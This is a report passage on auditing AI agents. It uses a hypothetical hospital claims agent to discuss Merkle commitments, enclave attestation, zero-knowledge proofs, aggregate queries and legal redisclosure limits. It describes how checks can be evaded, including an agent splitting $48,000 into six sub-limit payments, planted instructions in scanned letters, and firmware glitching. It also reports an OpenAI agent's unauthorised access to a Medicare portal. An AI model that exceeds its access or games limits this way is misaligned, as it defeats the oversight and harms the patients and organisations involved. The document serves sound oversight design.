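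An injury calls for direct inspection. If the agent wrongly finds that a patient doesn't qualify for publicly funded treatment and her condition worsens, the hospital has a strong reason to favor explanations that don't blame it. The regulator therefore needs the original session, the approval policy in force at the time, the record of what the reviewer saw and the developer's copy of the exchange. An audit report might show that the hospital was generally careful, and insurance might pay the patient, but neither can establish why she was refused. The hospital should put a legal hold on those records the day it learns of the injury, before it commissions any report.

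## Technical proof in place of reading the records

With an audit report, the insurer doesn't have to read patients' files, but the auditor still reads some of them, and the insurer has to trust her. Four technical methods can reduce how much anyone has to read. The hospital can commit to its records and reveal a few later, run its policy check on hardware that attests to the software it is running, prove a fact about a record without showing the record, or let the insurer run approved queries on the whole log.

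### Committing to records and opening a few

A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of records without revealing them. If the hospital sends one to the insurer every evening, the hospital can later reveal a single record and show that it hasn't changed. The last hash in a hash chain also fixes the records, but it is poorly suited to revealing just one, because the insurer would need every record written between Monday morning and Monday evening to check a morning record against the evening's hash.

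A Merkle tree avoids this. The hospital's software hashes each of the day's 2,000 high-risk records, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,000 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, is left after 11 rounds in total. If a round starts with an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. The root takes 32 bytes, and changing any record would change it.

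Suppose the insurer asks about the $12,000 refund. The hospital sends that record and, for each level of the tree, the one neighbouring hash needed to continue upwards. The insurer hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair and repeats. If it arrives at the root it received in August, the record is the original. For *n* records, the proof takes up:

proof size = ⌈log₂ n⌉ × 32 bytes

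The brackets mean rounding up. For 2,000 records, the proof has 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. For all 100,000 daily calls, it would need only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. The other records stay at the hospital.

This makes sampling harder to cheat. The insurer can wait until it has the root, then pick 40 positions at random, and the hospital has to reveal exactly those records. The hashes for all 40 total 14 kB. The hospital could also make each field a separate entry in the tree, which would let it show the amount and the approver while keeping the patient's name hidden. With ten fields per record, the tree would have 20,000 entries and each proof would need 15 hashes. Each entry needs a random value mixed in, as with any hash of short content.

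An opened record shows only that the hospital had committed to it by that evening and that nobody has altered it since. The insurer has to trust only the hash function and its own copy of the root to verify this. But a dishonest hospital could keep two versions of the log and send one root to the insurer and another to the regulator. Each version would pass inspection, so the recipients have to compare roots to detect this.

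The method takes little computing time. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging program for agents on personal computers, built around a Merkle tree. On a desktop machine, the median time to record an action was at most 1.3 milliseconds. The program handled about 400 actions a second, while the hospital's agent averages just over one. Producing a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds. A test with 100,000 entries, the hospital's daily total, was impractical because the program reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry. This flaw is specific to the program, since public logs of website certificates use the same kind of tree for billions of entries.

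The tree protects whatever the hospital puts into it, whether or not it is true. Zhang's program records what an agent claims to have done without checking whether the claim is true. It also writes nothing when it blocks a forbidden action, so an investigator would not learn that the agent had attempted it.

### Records that stay sealed until an incident or a date

The hospital can also commit to full records that nobody outside may read yet. Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss this for AI developers in *Part II* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, where they propose attaching a small, secure processor to AI chips to check how developers use them. In one version, the device takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores only their hashes. At an audit, the developer must produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the computation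 got from one snapshot to the next.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to protect the developer's secrets. The logs could stay on site and be opened only after an incident, like an aeroplane's black box, or regulators could get access after a set delay, when the secrets are worth less. They warn that checking such material by hand could take skilled engineers a long time. The device is still a proposal, and they estimate that new chips with it built in would take roughly four to eight years to replace chips without it at the leading developers.

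The hospital can seal a log without new chips. It could encrypt each session's full content and split the key among itself, the insurer and a law firm, so that any two of them can open the file. The insurer then couldn't browse the records alone, but it could open them with the law firm if the hospital tried to block an investigation. Someone outside the hospital should hold the encrypted copy, because if the hospital lost the only one, the commitment would prove that a record was missing but wouldn't recover it.

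Fewer files are exposed if sealed content is opened only after an incident, but somebody has to recognise the incident. Opening the content after a set delay doesn't require that judgement, but the evidence arrives late. The delay also has to be shorter than the retention period, because an insurer that has to wait 18 months can't read content that the hospital deletes after 12.

### Attestation that a policy check ran

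A commitment fixes what the log contains but doesn't show that the hospital's software enforced its approval rule. For that, the hospital could run the rule inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what an enclave is running. Applied to refunds, the process has five steps:

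1. The hospital publishes the source code of a small program, the gate. It lets a refund above $10,000 through only with a supervisor's signature on that amount and account.
2. As the gate and the software beneath it load, the processor hashes each layer. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The processor signs the measurements with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
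4. The insurer, or someone it trusts, builds the gate from the published code and checks that the measurements match. The signed report must include a random number the insurer has just sent, so the hospital can't reuse an old report.
5. For each refund, the gate signs a hash of the request and its decision.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to an agent whose developer wants to keep it secret. A public wrapper program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through a guardrail, and the enclave issues a fresh attestation with each response. The user can check, without seeing the agent, that the guardrail ran. *KNOX* (2026) attests each step of an agent's run. It also signs the policy together with the user request it came from, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

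The certificate certifies that a known program on a genuine chip processed this request before producing this result. It doesn't establish that every payment went through the program, since a clerk with the bank password could still send money directly. The hospital should therefore keep the agent's bank credential only inside the gate. The agent can then pay from that account only through the check, which is a much stronger guarantee than a certificate that the check ran.

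The insurer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which writes the lowest layers of software and doesn't publish them. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining risk as collusion between the manufacturer and the cloud provider, but add that a vulnerability in any layer could also defeat the protection. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which a brief change in voltage, timed to the moment a chip checks its firmware's signature, can make an unprotected chip accept false firmware. A hospital that wanted to cheat would find this easier with a server on its own premises, so the insurer should prefer that the server be in a cloud provider's data centre.

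The computing overhead is low. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5% for running a language model in their enclave, a far heavier job than comparing a refund with a limit. Preparing the software is probably the larger burden, since every layer above the chip's own firmware has to produce identical measurements when an outsider rebuilds it.

Attesting a check doesn't make it more accurate. Running Anthropic's screening model in an enclave would prove that it had examined every action, but the model would miss just as many bad ones. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which covers agents on shared supercomputers, tries to attest something closer to what people want to know. Its system attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job, and also looks for patterns across several agents. For the hospital, that could include a running total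 of refunds across the agents that share the work.

Another approach is to require signed statements from separate systems before an action goes ahead. In an example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent must collect signatures from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner before it can deploy new software. Each signature identifies the deployment and has an expiry time, and the request fails if any signature is missing. For a refund, the billing system could sign that the patient had overpaid, and the approval server could sign that a supervisor had agreed. The agent couldn't reuse last week's approval, and the insurer would have two independent sources for the facts the gate relies on.

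### Zero-knowledge proofs

With attestation, the insurer has to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to show the insurer that a statement about hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data.

Suppose the hospital has committed to a refund record containing an amount *a*, an account *k* and an approval signature *s*. The insurer knows the commitment and the supervisor's public key, which anyone can use to check her signature. The hospital wants to prove:

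a ≤ $10,000, or s is the supervisor's valid signature on (a, k)

The hospital and the insurer first agree on this rule and translate it into equations. The hospital's software then uses the hidden values to compute a proof that they satisfy the equations and match the commitment. The insurer's software checks the proof. The insurer learns that the record meets the rule, but not the amount, the account or which half of the rule applied. The hospital can repeat this for all 2,000 committed records, so the insurer doesn't have to rely on a sample.

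*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept that links the agent, request, context and policy while keeping private details of the authorisation hidden.

Simple policy checks appear fast enough for daily use, though few good measurements exist. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) claims to prove in under a second whether an agent's recorded output resembles the output of a second run. The proof covers only the comparison, so the auditor has to trust whoever performed the second run. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that the published delays for the earlier Aegis Protocol came from a simulation. If one refund proof took a second, the hospital could cover a day's high-risk records in 33 minutes on one machine.

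Proving that a language model produced a particular answer takes far more work, because the proof has to cover billions of multiplications. The table uses figures from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The hardware and text lengths differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

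| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 14 seconds on a laptop |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small and Large, 16 tokens | 104 and 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds on one graphics processor |

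The FlashProve time follows from its reported speed of about 111 tokens a second. Anthropic built FlashProve, but this description comes from Solberg, who developed a competing system. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows each text, while Sable checks every token of a reply.

At Sable's speed, proofs for 2,000 high-risk calls a day would take 51 hours of computing, which three graphics processors could handle. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per proof, they would cost $128 a day. Both estimates assume each call fits within 4,096 tokens. That is optimistic, because a 200 kB full record holds about 50,000 tokens of English text. The longest text in Sable's tests had 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds to prove.

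Size is a bigger problem. One Sable proof takes 134.8 MiB, so a day's proofs would fill about 283 GB, some 700 times as much as the full records they were meant to replace. Sable's proofs also reveal some values from the computation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and the hospital would reach that number in ten days. He therefore recommends Sable for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs take about 19 MB each.

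Some ways to check a model's work take less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that uses a Merkle tree to commit to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals the values along one path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But a path covers only a small part of the computation, and revealing it exposes some of the model's weights.

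The proof also applies only to the exact computation the two sides agreed on. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary between machines, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers. On one standard text, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The hospital would have to run the whole-number version as its agent, because the proof would not cover the original.

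Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that a certain model wrote "refund $12,000" in response to certain text. Whether the patient was owed the money depends on facts outside the computation. Chiesa and Guan (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study this problem for tasks that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement, a physical experiment or the web. They show that in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge proof system can cover all such tasks, even if both sides can compute for much longer than the task takes. But if the source signs each answer, every such task can have an efficient zero-knowledge proof.

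The hospital can apply this result directly by having the supervisor sign each approval and the bank sign each confirmation. Its proofs can then rely on those signatures without revealing the contents of the approvals or confirmations. The signatures show who gave each answer, but not whether the supervisor looked at the request before approving it.

### Approved questions about the whole log

Sometimes the insurer only wants to know about the records as a whole, such as how many large refunds lacked an approval last year or whether the agent makes more errors with older patients' bills. The hospital could let the insurer's software run on the log and release only the totals.

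Trask and colleagues describe an arrangement of this kind for testing AI models that uses an enclave and PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. One party starts the enclave on a cloud service, and both parties check its measurements. Each then uploads its private material and code, and nothing runs until both approve it. A party can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator receives aggregate results, and the enclave shuts down.

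On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first use of this arrangement with a company's private model. AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material.

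The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *Announcement* (27 March 2026). The two plan to develop ways to evaluate AI when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, but the announcement reports no results.

The 2026 pilot is good evidence that two organisations with real secrets can agree to work this way. It is weaker evidence that the method is secure, because the participants wrote the accounts themselves and Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. The pilot also tested a model, whereas the hospital would be analysing a log. The closest precedent is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that Trask and colleagues mention, which tests medical AI on data that never leaves the institution holding it.

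The hospital's log would be the private material, and the insurer's question would be the code. The enclave should first recompute the Merkle root from the log and compare it with the roots the insurer already holds, so the hospital can't load an edited copy. The answer supports a claim such as "three of last year's 1,140 large refunds in the committed log had no matching approval" (illustrative figures). The insurer has to trust the enclave and check its question carefully beforehand. The computing overhead is again under 5%, but someone at the hospital has to read and approve every question.

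Totals can still expose individuals. If the insurer learns that August's refunds totaled $611,000, or $599,000 without one particular patient, it can work out that she received $12,000. The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. For a count, the average size of the noise is 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the count is off by two on average.

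Noise of that size does little harm when the insurer compares error rates across thousands of bills. But the insurer can't reliably tell from noisy counts whether any refund went out without approval, because differential privacy hides the effect of any single record, including that of an unapproved refund. For such questions, the hospital should release exact counts and have a person check that no combination of questions singles out a patient.

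Some questions, such as how many scanned letters contained planted instructions, require reading the text rather than counting fields. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model on private text inside protected hardware, with a second model from a different vendor supervising it. The hospital could use such a system to read the letters and return a count. The count would be only as accurate as the model, and a letter that misled the claims agent might also mislead the model reading it.

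Whoever approves the questions decides what outsiders can discover. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The hospital could refuse an awkward question or, if it had started the enclave, switch it off before the answer came out. The contract should require the hospital to record every refusal and interrupted run, and allow the insurer to read the records itself if a pattern emerges.

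### What a proof about a record leaves open

All four methods can work correctly and still miss the agent that sent $48,000 to one account as six payments of $8,000. The hospital can open all six records and show that they are genuine. The attested gate ran six times and correctly passed each payment as below the limit. A zero-knowledge proof confirms that all six met the rule, and a query for large refunds without approval returns zero. The fault is in the rule, which limits each payment but should limit the running total. Someone has to read the policy to see what it would allow, so the hospital should at least publish the rule its proofs refer to.

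None of these methods can find a payment that never entered the log. That still takes an outside record, though it can be very small. Each evening, the bank could tell the insurer the number and total value of transfers from the agent's account. The hospital would then prove in zero knowledge that its committed refunds have the same count and total. An omitted refund would show up as a mismatch, and the insurer wouldn't see any patient names. The check would still miss payments from a second bank account that the insurer didn't know about.

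Some rules are also too vague to turn into a program. Zhao gives the example of "discloses no identifying information", which depends on what a reader could work out from the text. A model could estimate how often the agent breaks that rule, but a person would have to read some of the messages to know whether the estimate was accurate.

A nightly Merkle root is the sensible place to start because it requires almost no resources and the other methods can build on it. The gate is worth adding for payments and other actions the hospital can't undo. The table matches methods to claims the hospital might make.

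| Claim | Suitable method | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the original record of the August refund" | Commitment with later opening | The root, in the insurer's hands since August |
| "No payment above the limit went out without approval" | Attested gate holding the only bank credential, or a zero-knowledge proof for every committed record | The bank's count and total; the supervisor's signature on each amount and account |
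| "The model you tested is the one that answered" | Attestation, or a proof of the model's computation if the insurer doesn't trust the chip | A record linking the answer to the action |
| "The agent is equally accurate for older and younger patients" | Approved question that returns totals | An independent check of which bills were wrong |
| "A regulator can read the session if a patient is hurt" | Sealed record | A copy and enough of the key held outside the hospital |
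| "The agent never reveals more than it needs to" | None of the four alone | A person reading a sample of messages |
| "$10,000 is the right limit" | None | Evidence about past losses, and someone's judgement |

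## How limits on passing information on affect oversight

An auditor who reads the hospital's log may learn something that a regulator, another hospital or an injured patient needs to know, but the law or her contract may forbid her to tell them. A redisclosure limit restricts what someone who received information under conditions may do with it. The claims agent's log can fall under several such limits at once, because it contains information about patients, payments and a supplier's software.

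### Where the limits come from

HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors. eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2025) contains stricter rules for addiction treatment records, known as 42 CFR Part 2. The Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act protects customer data held by financial institutions, and *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), sets out what recipients may do with that data. In Europe, the EU AI Act's *Article 78* imposes confidentiality on the people who apply the Act. Contracts, courts and state laws on advanced AI impose other limits.

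| Source | Whom it binds | What they may pass on | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | What the patient or a listed exception allows | 50 years after the patient's death |
| 42 CFR Part 2 | Addiction-treatment programmes and most recipients of their records | What the patient's consent, a listed exception or a court order allows | No general end date |
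| Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act | Companies that receive customer data from a financial institution | Usually what the original purpose requires, plus answers to a proper subpoena | No general end date |
| Article 78 | EU and national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act | What EU or national law allows | No end date for secrecy; authorities delete data they no longer need |
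| State frontier-AI laws | Mostly nobody; they let developers black out published documents | Whatever the developer leaves in | Varies; California developers keep the full text for five years |
| Auditor's contract | The auditor and her staff | What the contract allows | As the contract says |
| Protective order for health records | The parties to a lawsuit | What the case requires | The end of the case, when they return or destroy their copies |

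Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code in particular. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that authorities need confidentiality to trust each other and cooperate. Article 78 does not stop them from exchanging information within the EU or issuing warnings. The EU AI Act also lets them send confidential information to regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. A Spanish regulator could therefore warn a French one about a faulty claims agent, but would need an agreement with Singapore before sending the confidential file there.

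Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary" while a company can simply assert that something is secret. The first complaint seems overstated, since the Act applies that test to the data an authority requests, not to what it later shares. The second is more plausible, because checking whether something is a trade secret takes much more work than claiming it is.

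State laws have a similar weakness. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. All four let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety plans, and none had a procedure for contesting a redaction. Almost any commercially valuable secret can qualify, including the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability. If competitors could copy a new safety test from its basic idea, the developer could redact the whole description, and readers could not judge the test. California's enacted law, SB 53, at least requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they can.

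### One record, from the hospital to a court

Suppose the claims agent bills an insurer for a patient's stay in the hospital's addiction unit. The full log record contains her name, the billing code and a reasoning trace that mentions opioid withdrawal. Part 2 covers the record because the unit presents itself as providing addiction treatment and receives federal assistance, which can be as little as a tax exemption. An ordinary emergency doctor's note about an overdose would usually fall under HIPAA alone.

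The table assumes that the patient has not given any consent that allows wider sharing.

| Recipient | How the record may travel | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Whole, where the vendor needs it to provide the service | A written agreement to follow Part 2 |
| Insurer's auditor | Whole, on the premises or as a protected copy | A written agreement to limit its use |
| Health regulator | Whole, if an audit required by law can't use de-identified data | A court order if the regulator is investigating the hospital outside the audit exceptions |
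| Public health authority | De-identified only | A public health purpose |
| Civil court | Only the essential parts | A court order, plus a subpoena if the holder refuses |
| Another hospital studying the same agent | Not at all with the patient's identity; possibly in de-identified form | No restriction in the vendor's contract |

The vendor must promise to resist attempts to get the record through a court, except where Part 2 allows them. HIPAA also requires a contract that states the permitted uses, according to the text in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The exception in Part 2 covers information the vendor needs to serve the hospital, so it probably doesn't cover keeping the record to train the vendor's next model.

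The auditor can normally return patient-identifying information only to the hospital that gave it to her. She may report that the agent used the wrong billing code if the report doesn't identify anyone, but she can't give the record itself to a second regulator. An exception for audits of Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, covers civil and administrative investigations. An auditor in such a case may also share the record with contractors helping with the audit.

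If the hospital's regulator is not using an audit exception, it must secure any Part 2 records it discovers among the documents it collected and stop using them at once. It then has up to 120 days to apply for a court order, return the records or destroy them. HIPAA by itself is more permissive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 164.512* (2020) allows a hospital to disclose patient data to a health oversight agency for audits, inspections and investigations authorised by law.

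Before authorising disclosure in a civil case, a judge must find that other ways of getting the information are unavailable or ineffective, and that the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and her treatment. The patient and the hospital must have a chance to respond. The order allows the hospital to disclose the information but doesn't compel it to, so the hospital can refuse unless it receives both the order and a valid subpoena.

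If the patient has given a single consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations, an insurer that receives the record may generally pass it on under HIPAA's looser rules. It still can't use the record in proceedings against her without separate consent or a court order. Two otherwise identical log records may therefore have different permitted recipients, so the hospital should store the legal basis for each disclosure and the date any consent expires. Software could check both before exporting anything.

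An agent makes redaction harder because the same detail may appear in many records. If the harness adds a patient's file to the model's context, the records of the next ten calls may each include it. Deleting "opioid withdrawal" from the billing record would leave it in those ten. A search for "addiction" would also miss a record that mentions only methadone. Structured records avoid most of this problem, though a billing code can still reveal the diagnosis.

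### What oversight loses

Suppose the insurer's auditor finds that the agent has been sending patient summaries to an outside address. If her contract forbids her to tell the privacy regulator, the regulator may never start an investigation. If she can describe the problem but not hand over the evidence, the regulator has to request the records itself, and the hospital may have deleted some by then. A 120-day pause would use up a third of the 12 months for which the hospital keeps full content.

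Secrecy also makes an auditor's conclusion difficult to check. METR can alert readers to a disagreement by objecting publicly to Anthropic's redactions, but readers can't tell who is right without seeing the redacted material. A second evaluator with access to the same material could judge, so a contract that lets the auditor share her evidence with one other reviewer would be more useful than the right to object publicly.

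A fault can affect many companies without looking unusual at any of them. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same agent, and each averages two unexplained refund errors a month. If errors occur independently, a given hospital will have four or more about one month in seven, so four is little cause for concern. But if all 20 have four in the same month, the total is 80 instead of the expected 40, which would almost never happen by chance. The vendor could spot this pattern from the 20 error counts, without any patient names, but not if each hospital's contract makes even its count confidential.

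How these limits affect an injured patient depends on whose records she needs. The hospital may give her her own Part 2 record. If she wants to show that the agent wrongly refused treatment to others, she also needs their records and must satisfy the court's tests. If an auditor received identifying information without consent, a court can't order them to release their copy for this purpose. If the hospital has deleted the original, the only remaining copy may be the auditor's, which the patient can't use.

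Protective orders can also make it harder for later victims to obtain evidence. HIPAA lets a party obtain health records by subpoena if it seeks an order that limits their use to that lawsuit and requires their return or destruction afterwards. The order protects other patients, but if the case settles, a second person injured by the same agent may have to request all the records again.

### Whether secrecy makes people more candid

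The main argument for these limits is that people record and share more when they don't expect the information to hurt them. Federal Register's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017) argues that people may avoid addiction treatment if a record of it could lead to prosecution or the loss of their job, home or custody of a child. AI companies can similarly argue that they would keep fuller logs if outsiders couldn't use them freely.

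Aviation has limited the release of cockpit recordings for decades. US airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, but the law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, from releasing the audio to the public. The NTSB does publish a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. In a lawsuit, a judge may let the parties hear the recording only if the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, and must then restrict how they use it.

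This is good evidence that investigators can use sensitive recordings and publish the facts without releasing everything, but not that secrecy makes pilots candid, because the recorder runs whether or not they trust the investigators. The NTSB has recommended cockpit video recorders since 2000, but pilots' unions have opposed them despite the protection for audio, partly because they fear leaks.

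Voluntary safety reports are a better test of how limits on passing information on affect oversight. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 made a similar descent and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

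The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting reports the following year. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports, although some people may be more interested in the waiver than in confidentiality.

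Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year before a law introduced in 2001 made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. In the first year under the law, they filed more than 900, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker in *Just Culture*. Controllers are very unlikely to have made 60 times as many mistakes that year, so they were probably reporting more of them. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality may account for only part of the increase.

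Confidential reports still have to reach someone who can act on them. In 2009, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA wasn't getting the full benefit of the airlines' own reporting programmes, partly because it received too little of their data to identify national trends.

These examples support protecting a hospital clerk who reports that she approved a refund without reading it, but they give much weaker support to letting an AI company withhold its agent's logs. The company can record the agent automatically, and a regulator can require it to, whether or not anyone is comfortable with the results. The company's worries also differ from a pilot's, since it may fear competitors, lawsuits or embarrassment. The aviation rules combine compulsory recording, publication of the relevant facts and protection for people who volunteer more information. An AI rule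 that copied only the secrecy would leave out the recording and publication that make secrecy useful for safety.

### The New York Times litigation against OpenAI

The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission. They wanted ChatGPT conversations partly to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days.

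ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) notes that a narrower, negotiated arrangement replaced this broad preservation order. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but the company still had to retain what it had already preserved.

The parties also disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first sought 120 million, then accepted a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only conversations that involved the publishers' work. It said that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, subject to the protective order in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

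The publishers had good reasons to want the conversations that looked irrelevant. If OpenAI chose the search terms, it could miss copying that didn't match them, even without meaning to. The publishers also needed the other conversations to work out what share of ChatGPT's use involved their articles, which they couldn't estimate from a batch selected by OpenAI. By the formula for sample sizes, if the search caught every copy and found none in a random sample of 20 million conversations, that would show with 95% confidence that the rate of copying was below about 0.15 per million conversations.

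Such a large sample can still do harm after OpenAI has removed names, phone numbers and other obvious identifiers, because a friend might recognise a person from her description of a divorce or an illness. The protective order therefore still matters, but it also keeps the sample within the lawsuit, so a safety researcher can't use the sample to study whether ChatGPT gave people dangerous medical advice.

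In a similar arrangement, an insurer that suspects the hospital's agent of frequent billing errors could receive a random sample of records without patients' names, chosen by someone other than the hospital. The hospital would have to agree in advance on a way to reopen individual records, because without claim numbers the insurer may be able to tell that a payment was wrong but not which payment to correct.

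### The Australian Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics in a data portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion. It didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

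The notice therefore came 84 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August it did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later, on 24 September, according to the dates in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the organisations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had decided to wait, and Kwon did not blame a privacy law or a confidentiality agreement. He said the company had since learnt that telling people early is better, even with partial information.

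Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. If that is right, the Australian government depended on a foreign company reading its own logs, recognising the problem and choosing to report it. Relaxing the rules on what recipients may share wouldn't have helped, because nobody outside OpenAI had received the information yet.

OpenAI is still searching for other incidents. Information Age reported that the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors. OpenAI says the Medicare agent did not access personal health records. The government is conducting its own review, but it can test that statement properly only if it can compare the portal's logs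 with OpenAI's.

### Ways to share more without sharing everything

The hospital should first prepare different views of the same action for different readers. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that auditors need permissions and policy versions, while an affected person may need only the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to seek a correction. The views should share one action identifier and lead back to the same source record. A patient could then quote the identifier on her notice, and an investigator could use it to find the full session without the patient receiving the hospital's internal data.

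This works well when the hospital is honest, but whoever prepares the views also chooses what to leave out. The recipient should be able to check her view against a hash the hospital committed to earlier, and ask an independent reviewer to read the source if something important is missing. Only one of the 63 public artifacts Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly showed a way for people to challenge an agent's action, so developers and buyers shouldn't assume a system will already have one.

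A duty to report serious incidents would address the delay in reporting the Medicare breach more directly. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. The duty should require notice to the affected organisation as well as a regulator. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, but the Medicare breach might not have met its definition, and a report in California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. A short first notice could give the time, the system and the suspected access, with a fuller account later. Some early notices will be wrong, but that is usually a smaller problem than letting the victim's logs expire.

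Hattingh proposes that developers who redact trade secrets send the redactions and their reasons to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's case. Developers also couldn't use trade secrecy to hide information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still redact it for security reasons. Reviewing them would require staff with enough technical knowledge to recognise an excuse, but a regulator could begin with the redactions that remove a test's method or result.

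States have a reason to decide early how far trade-secret exemptions should extend. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as constitutionally protected property. The government could therefore owe Monsanto compensation for publishing data the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not for publishing data submitted after the law stopped making that promise. Hattingh worries that laws with unlimited trade-secret exemptions will lead AI companies to expect secrecy, making it harder for states to demand disclosure later.

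Whistleblower exceptions are useful when an organisation refuses to report. Under HIPAA's text, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital is protected from liability if a worker or contractor discloses patient data in the good-faith belief that the hospital is breaking the law or endangering patients. The disclosure can go to a health oversight agency or a public health authority with power to investigate. According to the US health department's *Whistleblower Guidance*, the exception does not cover disclosures to the media, or to a law enforcement agency that isn't also a suitable oversight body.

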